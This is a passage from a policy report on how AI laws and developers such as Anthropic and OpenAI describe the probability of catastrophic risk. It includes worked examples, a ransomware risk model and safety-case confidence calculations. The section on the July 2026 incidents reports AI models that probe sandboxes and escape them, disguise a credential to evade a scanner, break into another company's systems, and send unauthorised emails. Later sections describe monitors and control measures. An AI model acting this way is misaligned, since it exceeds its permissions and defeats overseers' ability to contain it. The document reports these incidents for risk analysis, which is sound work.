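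Whichever level applies, the audit checks whether the developer complied with the rules, not whether the risk is acceptable. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material deviations from the rules. This could uncover serious failures, such as managers who ignored a threshold or engineers who never ran a promised test. Neither New York nor California requires such an audit. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have introduced annual audits in 2030, but the final Act omits them. The delay until 2030 was meant to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

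Illinois lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. The fee cannot depend on the result, neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including access to experts in frontier model safety. An auditor that hopes to be hired again next year may still be reluctant to report problems.

### The European approach

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which arise from the models' high-impact capabilities and can spread widely. A systemic risk must also have a significant impact on the European market, through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The definition sets no threshold for deaths or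 damage, and the Act sets no maximum acceptable probability.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Developers have to show that they comply, either by following the code or by some other adequate means. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each of these, the developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept, estimates the risk from its model, and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.

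The acceptance criteria are usually risk tiers defined by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. The developer must also include a safety margin for the limits of its tests, the possible failure of its safeguards, and changes in the risk. Suppose its experts think that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 on a test of hacking skill. If the test may understate the model's ability by 8 points, and users may improve its performance by another 7 after release, the developer should treat 45 as the limit. The code does not specify how large the margin must be or how confident the developer must be that it is large enough.

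The code requires developers to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. They can use a risk score, a matrix that combines probability with severity, or a probability distribution, and the estimates may be numerical, verbal or something in between. The code would allow one developer to report a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and another to report that such an attack is "unlikely" and its impact "high". The word "unlikely" could describe probabilities thousands of times apart.

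The developer must then send European regulators a report that justifies its decision to accept the risk and states the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case with its assumptions written down. The main difference from British nuclear practice is that the developer, not the regulator, writes the criteria for judging the argument. European regulators can challenge these criteria as inadequate, but the code contains no number they can cite.

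### Bills in Congress

In October 2026 the press reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating a draft federal bill among members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

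The draft uses California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion to determine when the government may intervene, whereas California uses it to determine which risks a developer has to assess and manage. The smallest risk that could justify stopping a model under the draft would therefore be one that only just meets the state definition. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), no AI incident that the leading developers have disclosed has caused harm on this scale. The government would have to predict an unprecedented event and show that it was close.

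"Imminent" makes this harder because it describes when a harm may happen, not how probable it is. Suppose evaluators conclude that a model has a 1 in 5 chance of enabling a terrorist group to make a deadly virus, but that the group would need two years. This is an enormous risk by the standards of any industry described so far, yet a judge might well decide that it isn't imminent. The draft's 72-hour deadline for independent evaluators to report to the Commerce Department would also apply only to an "imminent enumerated risk".

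The draft also puts the burden of proof on the government. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend one. A lack of evidence would help the developer, unlike in a safety case, because the department could hardly show that an untested model posed an imminent risk.

One reason to involve a judge is that an official with the power to halt a model could misuse it against a company the government dislikes, or act on weak evidence. The US government had already forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* attributes the suspension to export controls. That experience may help explain why Anthropic wanted a court to decide, though it also gave the company an obvious interest in the outcome.

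Safety advocates reacted angrily to the draft. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the journalist Shakeel Hashim objected that the draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and made models much harder to block than a rival bill would. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. He also called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done. On 20 October Anthropic admitted that the wording that would override state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. That revision would not by itself change the test for blocking a model.

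Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, with other members of both parties on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says it would create national requirements for risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports that vary with the size of the developer. The News International reports that it would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

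The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, licensed auditors under that draft would check whether a developer followed its own framework and whether its precautions were adequate. The Illinois audit lacks the second check, which would require somebody to decide what "adequate" means. An auditor would face the same question that the Atomic Energy Act left to nuclear regulators.

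A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 deals with probability more directly. It would make developers submit their most advanced models to the Department of Energy, which would test for the "likelihood of adverse AI incidents", including loss of control and attacks on infrastructure. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to participate in order to deploy their models. The published accounts give no level of likelihood at which a model would fail the tests.

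Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have also drafted a bill on catastrophic risks. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework, and a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue developers for damages (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October, and in early November Baker Botts still described Anthropic's text as an early, private draft. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them to a different majority. Democrats are due to take control of both chambers then (HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews*, 2026).

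### The laws compared

In the table, "the state threshold" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

| Law or proposal | Operative words | Severity | Probability | Required confidence | Burden of proof | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "foreseeable and material risk" | the state threshold | no number | none for the safety of a model | normally on the state | in force |
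| New York RAISE Act, as amended | "foreseeable and material risk" | the state threshold | no number | none for safety, "reasonable belief" for reporting incidents | normally on the state | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | "foreseeable and material risk"; audit of whether the developer "substantially complied" | the state threshold | no number | none for safety, level of audit assurance not named | normally on the state | signed; frameworks and audits start in January 2028 |
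| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | assess and mitigate "systemic risks" | significant impact, no number | part of the definition of risk, no limit | none stated | on the developer, to show compliance | in force |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | proceed only if the risk is acceptable | developer sets the criteria | developer must estimate it, in numbers or words | a safety margin of no fixed size | on the developer, to justify its decision | voluntary, in use |
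| California SB 1047, earlier version | "reasonable assurance" | critical harm | "unreasonable risk" | reasonable assurance | on the developer | replaced in August 2024 |
| California SB 1047, final version | "reasonable care" | critical harm | "unreasonable risk" | none for safety | normally on the claimant | vetoed in 2024 |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | foreseeable, imminent risk | the state threshold | no number | enough to persuade a federal judge | on the Commerce Department | private draft at the last report, in November |

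## What probability language do AI developers use?

The law lets Anthropic and OpenAI choose how to express the results of their risk assessments, so they rely mostly on words in their main safety documents. Anthropic has called certain risks "very low", and OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a powerful model. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking capabilities in Astra, a model it was about to release.

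### Claims that a risk is low

In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. The report defined this as the risk that the model's own actions would contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes, excluding harm from people deliberately misusing the model. It concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

Anthropic had used nearly the same words four months earlier. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged that the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk. If the risk had risen from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year between the two reports, both could still have called it very low, and a reader comparing them would not have noticed the increase.

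Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, sets out what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low". Version 3, released in early 2026, recommends that developers of sufficiently capable models give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic promises to promote this recommendation but does not commit to following it unconditionally, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version broke promises on which many people had based important decisions.

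"Significantly more likely" is a relative standard, so the same model can pass or fail depending on what other companies do. If other AI systems already create a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe each year, a model that adds 1 in 1,000 raises the total by about a tenth, which its developer might consider insignificant. If ten companies reason this way, they roughly double the risk. The US nuclear safety goals are relative too, but they specify the permitted fraction, 0.1%, so an operator can calculate whether a plant meets them.

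### "Sufficiently minimize" and "acceptable levels"

OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, has two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open up new ones. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development.

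OpenAI decides for itself whether its safeguards are sufficient. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision with oversight from a board committee. Under US nuclear law, the regulator makes this kind of judgement, not the company that wants to run the reactor. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to acknowledge the change publicly and conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, which is another relative test.

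OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice. The risks it covers include incidents on about the scale that California's law treats as catastrophic. OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the tiers it uses to judge those risks describe what a model can do, such as enabling a novice to create a known biological threat, and have no probabilities attached. If the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", OpenAI will not deploy the model unless further safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The framework leaves the decision about what level is acceptable to a "holistic judgment".

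Google DeepMind also uses capability thresholds. Under its framework, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an "alert threshold". Such an alert prompts staff to act but gives outsiders no estimate of how probable harm is.

The table shows what Anthropic and OpenAI attached to their main terms. The entries cover the statements themselves, not the longer analyses behind them.

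| Developer and term | Event | Period | Number | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.6: "very low but not negligible" | the model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe | none | none | none |
| Anthropic's policy: "reliably low" | catastrophe | no length given | none | "reliably", with no level |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: "sufficiently minimized" | severe harm | none | none | none |
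| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework: "acceptable levels" | includes over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one incident | none | none | "appropriate safety margins", with no size |
| OpenAI on Astra: "cannot rule out" | the model has Critical cyber capability | at the time of the tests | none | some doubt remains, amount not given |

None of these statements contains a probability of severe harm. A developer may give one in a longer analysis, but people are most likely to quote the headline conclusion. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 uses a more formal model for misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developer did not intend) than for automated research or chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic…* describes that model and adds that the report covers the position on 15 July 2026, before the release of Claude Opus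 5. Readers can use that date to work out which models the report is about, but not whether "very low" means very low per year or over a model's lifetime.

The companies can write more precisely when they want to. In April 2026, Anthropic issued version 3.1 of its policy, partly to clarify its definition of the capability threshold for AI research after readers pointed out that the wording could be clearer.

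### What outside reviewers concluded

Anthropic asked METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, to review its reports. In its review of the sabotage report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". However, it considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

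That record is weak evidence about a rare disaster. By the rule of three, six weeks without a major incident would support 95% confidence only that such incidents happen less than once every two weeks. Counting conversations instead of weeks doesn't change the conclusion, because at the same rate of use the model will have just as many conversations in the next six weeks. Harm from sabotage also might not show up quickly, since Anthropic's definition concerns contributions to *later* catastrophes. METR reasonably treated the record as one consideration among several, but the record is little help in distinguishing a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in a million.

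METR was less satisfied with another claim of "very low" risk. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR reviewed two versions of the report and had access to some unpublished material (METR, 2026). METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The claim could still be true, but under the rules for a British safety case, where the operator carries the burden of proof, such a finding would be enough to stop the activity.

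Readers could not have told from Anthropic's wording alone which of the two claims METR would accept. Outside review therefore adds information that the probability word lacks, although METR repeated the word in its own verdict on sabotage without giving it a value.

Broader ratings of AI companies don't fill the gap. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, but ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because OpenAI ran a broader set of tests and worked with various external testers. A company can test broadly and use external testers but still underestimate a risk. The institute published the index in July 2026, the same month OpenAI disclosed the most serious containment failure it had reported so far.

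### The incidents of July 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes problems with a model that some of the company's employees had been using. In one task, the user told the model to post the results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the task's own instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted computing environment meant to contain it, and then posted on GitHub. Earlier models had given up. In another task, the model split a security credential into two pieces and disguised them so that a scanner would not recognise it.

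OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed such behaviour. The company suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions instead of single actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported that it had seen no "serious circumvention of safeguards" in the several weeks since.

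The next day OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sandbox through a previously unknown flaw and broken into the systems of at least one other company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that criticises OpenAI's restructuring, says the problem began two months earlier, when models in training learned how to exploit their training environment. Anthropic then said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

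OpenAI's statement of 20 July may have been accurate, because it concerned employees' monitored use of one model, while the Hugging Face breach happened during testing. But a reader could easily have taken the statement as reassurance about OpenAI's ability to contain its models in general. A claim about a clean record needs to specify the setting, just as a risk estimate needs to specify the exposure.

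Developers had already reported milder versions of this behaviour. In its February report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that the model had in rare instances sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks, and that it had aggressively acquired authentication tokens (digital credentials) during an internal trial (NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*). Anthropic attributed this to the model trying to complete its objective by any means possible. Readers of these reports had some warning of what kind of failure to expect, but they could not tell from the word "rare" how often to expect it or how much worse it might get.

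The incidents don't directly show that "very low" was wrong. Anthropic's conclusion was about catastrophes involving Opus 4.6, and the break-in was not a catastrophe and involved a different model. Even if the risk were 1 in 100 a year, there would usually be no catastrophe in the first year.

The incidents would be more informative if developers published the steps behind their estimates. Suppose one developer believes that its models have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of breaking into another company, and that 1 in 100 such break-ins would become a catastrophe. A second developer expects one break-in a year and thinks that 1 in 100,000 would become a catastrophe. Both calculate an annual risk of 1 in 100,000 and call it "very low". If a break-in happens in the first year, the second developer will have expected it, but the first should suspect that its estimate was badly wrong. If break-ins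 really happen once a year, the first developer's reasoning implies an annual risk of 1 in 100. Outsiders who are told only that the risk is "very low" cannot tell which of the two estimates a developer has made.

The number of disclosed incidents is also a poor way to compare companies. A developer that monitors its models closely will find more break-ins than one that doesn't look, and so may appear more dangerous.

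The Hugging Face breach also exposed a gap in what the promises covered. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a High model before deployment, but requires them during development only for a Critical model. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, makes a similar point, saying that progress had outpaced several risk-management practices and that risks were now emerging earlier, during development.

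### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It meant that its evidence was too weak to show that the model was below the Critical threshold, and was not estimating the probability of harm. The company then acted as though the model might be above the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that it expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

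Missing evidence therefore counts against the developer, as it does against the operator in a safety case. The developer has to stop if its tests are poor, which gives it a reason to improve them.

A model can trigger the precaution and still pose a low risk. Imagine that evaluators see a 10% chance that a model has reached the Critical threshold. If it has, it would have a 1 in 50 chance of causing severe harm within a year under ordinary safeguards, and a 1 in 5,000 chance under stricter ones. Ignoring the risk from a model below the threshold, the overall chance of severe harm is

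0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, or 1 in 500,

with ordinary safeguards, and

0.1 × 0.0002 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000,

with stricter ones. The evaluators cannot rule out Critical capability in either case, but only the second risk might deserve to be called low. If they later confirm that the model is Critical, the risk under the stricter safeguards rises to 1 in 5,000, although the model and the safeguards are the same as before.

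The phrase still doesn't specify how much doubt is enough to trigger the precaution. One company might consider a capability ruled out once its experts put the chance at 5%, while another might insist on 0.1%. OpenAI's framework gives no threshold, and it describes the precaution as something the company has done "out of an abundance of caution", not as something it must always do. The company had made a similar assumption before. Coulton's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a high risk.

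An expensive precaution also gives a company a motive to conclude that it *can* rule out the danger. GovAI reports that this was one justification for rewriting Anthropic's policy. Under the old version, if a model reached a higher threshold, Anthropic would have had to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause, so it had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one.

OpenAI's precautions with Astra substantially disrupted the company's work. After the Hugging Face breach and the first evidence about Astra, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards.) Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that many of Astra's workloads were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI also extended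 its monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools. When a monitor flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't rule out a real violation in that time, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, which applies "cannot rule out" reasoning to a single alert.

OpenAI confirmed the suspicion about Astra on 3 September, when it announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it the same day with stronger protections. The announcement presented the capability as a definite finding, but readers still had no figure for how likely the released model was to cause severe harm.

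### Safety cases as an aspiration

On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether to continue training a frontier model with reinforcement learning. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation first, ideally a safety case. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. It described safety cases as arguments "about risk". The Ministry of Defence's definition is stricter, since it requires a valid case that the system is safe for a stated use.

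Most of the guidelines concern precautions, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers should review training data, penalise models that cheat, and track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, with thresholds that block further progress. They should also use partly trained versions of the new model to attack their own sandboxes, and keep tamper-proof records of what it does. The article notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

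The guidelines also call for dissenting opinions, an account of the remaining risks, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that full implementation would put the industry far ahead of where it was. But he doubted that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and worried about relying on a list of risks that someone has thought of. He also wanted attempted violations to count as incidents even if a safeguard stopped them, which would produce better statistics because attempts are more common than successes.

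Seven weeks later, on 18 November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced "new processes such as safety cases" and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. At each stage, it asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI also said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor that had been less honest about its actions in tests and more inclined to proceed without permission. This shows that the company will sometimes withhold a model, but it decided to do so around the time it published the guidelines, so safety cases may have had little to do with the decision.

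*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, reports another containment failure at OpenAI. On 20 September a model in training used a misconfigured network service to get limited access to the internet, and the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This figure is easy to test, unlike a claim that the risk of losing control is very low.

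On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will send a team of six for four months to examine four claims, which Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
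- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but said the arrangement fell short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

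None of Apollo's four claims contains a probability, but evidence could prove some of them false. One recorded attempt at subversion would refute the claim that models have never attempted it during internal use, whereas the July break-ins could not refute the description "very low".

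## Can the risk from a frontier AI system be estimated as a number?

A developer could replace "very low" with a number if it had a credible way to calculate one. In a project from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for cyberattacks by people who use AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* models nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. Each model calculates an expected loss in dollars a year by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage it causes.

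### A ransomware attack, stage by stage

In one of the nine scenarios, a criminal gang of about ten people with around $1 million to spend breaks into a company of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a web application. The gang copies the company's data, encrypts the files and demands about $100,000. The first set of figures is the baseline, which describes such gangs without useful help from AI.

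Nobody publishes a list of these gangs, so Murray and colleagues started from an estimate of 700 groups and individuals who carry out attacks with rented ransomware. They assumed that 200 of these were gangs of about ten people, that 40% of the gangs attacked companies of this size, and that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data. About 29% of ransomware attacks begin with a software flaw, so they multiplied by that share and got about 10 gangs. Other plausible assumptions gave 1 to 40.

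They had three estimates of the number of attempts each gang makes in a year: 150 based on how much work ten people can do, 350 based on records of successful attacks, and 400 based on the income a gang needs to stay motivated. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. A published count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022 was not useful because it would have meant about 160,000 attempts a year for each person involved. It probably included every phishing email or automated scan.

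The probability of success depends on a series of stages, all of which the gang must complete. The table gives the chance that the gang completes each stage, assuming it has completed the one before. The low and high figures are the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Stage | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
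| Find the valuable systems and data | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spread to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collect the data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Stay in contact with the malware | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Send the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypt the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Get the victim to pay | 15% | 30% | 50% |

Multiplying the most likely figures down to encryption gives a success rate of about 6.4%. The expected number of successful attacks is then

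10 × 200 × 0.064 = 128 a year,

and about 38 of the victims pay. There is a small inconsistency here, because the estimate of 350 attempts assumed a success rate of about 10%. At 6.4%, the same records would imply about 550 attempts.

The range around 128 is very wide. If every input took its low value, there would be one successful attack every 12 years, and if every input took its high value, more than 8,000 a year. But the inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, and if their errors are unrelated, a rough calculation gives a 90% range that spans a factor of about 100. Murray and colleagues deal with this using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each input from its range and records the spread of the results.

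### From test scores to probabilities

To find out how AI changes these figures, the researchers used two sets of hacking tests. Cybench has 40 exercises, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench has 40 real security flaws. They chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each set and asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the gang's chance of getting into the network if it had an AI system that could solve a given task and all the easier ones.

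Ten of the model's inputs needed such answers, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers at a workshop and revised them. The process takes weeks or months, and only nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached agreed to take part.

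Because the model multiplies its inputs, several modest changes can have a large combined effect. Suppose AI raised the chance of getting into the network from 60% to 75%, of running malicious code from 50% to 65%, and of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 80%. The overall success rate would rise from 6.4% to about 11.9%. If the number of gangs also doubled and each made 300 attempts instead of 200, there would be about 710 successful attacks a year, 5.6 times the baseline. (These changes are invented.)

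The study considered two levels of AI. The first was the best available in October 2025, when leading systems solved 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. The second was a hypothetical system that could solve all the tasks. The experts expected higher losses from ransomware at both levels. In the simulations based on their estimates, a minority of very bad outcomes raised the average loss above the middle half of the results.

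The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. One expert gave a figure for an AI-assisted gang that was three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. On a panel of nine, lapses like these can affect the result.

Murray and colleagues had the resources to consult human experts on only one scenario, which involved ransomware. For the other eight, they asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different security experts. When they also tried this on the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's. Anyone who uses the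 result therefore has to choose between the two panels' estimates, and that choice can affect the estimated risk more than the AI system's test score does.

In two of the nine scenarios, the models even implied that the AI of October 2025 reduced the risk. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, but part of the reduction came from how they expressed uncertainty. For quantities, the study calculates the average from the bounds and the most likely value:

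(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

Suppose the baseline estimate for the number of attacks is 10, with bounds of 1 and 40, which gives an average of 13.5. If the language model then predicts 11, with bounds of 8 and 14, the average is 11. The calculated risk falls even though the estimate rose from 10 to 11, because the new range leaves out the high values.

Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders don't adapt. The first assumption can make a well-protected system look more dangerous than it is. In the invented example, if the developer's safeguards stopped nine gangs in ten from using the system, AI would add about 58 successful attacks a year instead of about 580. The researchers left safeguards out of their models because they thought determined attackers could get past most of those in use at the time.

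Finally, an expected loss, such as the expected casualties of a rocket launch, doesn't distinguish many small harms from one rare catastrophe. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find extreme outcomes hard to estimate and suggest modelling such outcomes separately. They call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Estimates in bands

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to calculate accident frequencies from the probabilities of the failures that lead to them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a version for AI. Assessors work systematically through possible hazards and trace how each could arise from a characteristic of the AI system and cause harm in society. They then put each risk into a band, record their assumptions and uncertainty, and combine the results in a report card. According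 to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the older methods assume that analysts can identify most of the ways a system could fail in advance, and the AI version does not derive exact probabilities from past failures.

This method is broader than the SaferAI study, but less detailed. Its designers want assessors to look beyond the hazards that people usually mention, whereas Murray and colleagues selected nine scenarios and say they would need many more to estimate the total risk. An assessor who examines hundreds of hazards can't spend months with a panel of experts on each one, so it makes sense to use bands.

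Assessors who use bands still have to judge probabilities. If one band runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, they have to decide whether a risk is above or below 1 in 10,000. Bands are also hard to add up. Ten separate risks of 1 in 10,000 each come to about 1 in 1,000, so a system with ten risks at the bottom of a band has a total risk at the top of it. A report card that showed only the highest band reached would not show this.

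### Confidence in an argument of seven parts

A risk estimate needs a confidence level, and in a safety case that confidence depends on the whole argument. Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging such arguments. The writer first makes the argument logically sound, then searches for defeaters, which are reasons it might be wrong, and records the defeaters and the response to each in the safety case (*Assurance 2.0*, 2020). The writer assigns probabilities afterwards, because a calculation can't correct faulty logic.

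Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the method to a draft argument that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test a model for a type of attack that nobody has invented yet. The draft therefore claims that, if a new type of AI-enabled attack appears, it will take at most seven days to detect it and take the model offline. Three smaller claims support this:

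- Monitoring will detect every new type of attack within one day.
- The developer will update its safety case within five days of that.
- It will take the model offline within one more day.

Each of the three smaller claims has some evidence and a side-claim that gives a reason to think the evidence is relevant. For example, a successful shutdown drill is relevant only if it resembled a real emergency. A further side-claim is that the three smaller claims together establish the seven-day limit. The argument therefore has seven parts that can be wrong.

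The product method multiplies the confidence in each part. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1:

confidence ≥ 1 − (doubt₁ + doubt₂ + … + doubt₇).

For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assumed confidence of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 in the evidence, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 in its relevance, and 0.8 in the final side-claim. Multiplying these values gives 0.17. The other method subtracts the total doubt, 1.5, from 1, which gives −0.5, and they treat this as zero. The argument as a whole therefore provides little or no assurance, even though each part is more likely than not to be right.

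They then asked how confident someone must be in each part to be 95% confident in the conclusion, if all seven have the same confidence *p*. By the product method,

*p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* = 0.9927.

By the sum of doubts,

7*p* − 6 = 0.95, so *p* = 0.9929.

Both come to about 99.3%, which leaves only 0.7% for doubt about each part. It is hard to imagine being that sure that executives would withdraw a profitable product within a day. The full safety case is also much longer, and if it had 100 parts, each would need about 99.95%.

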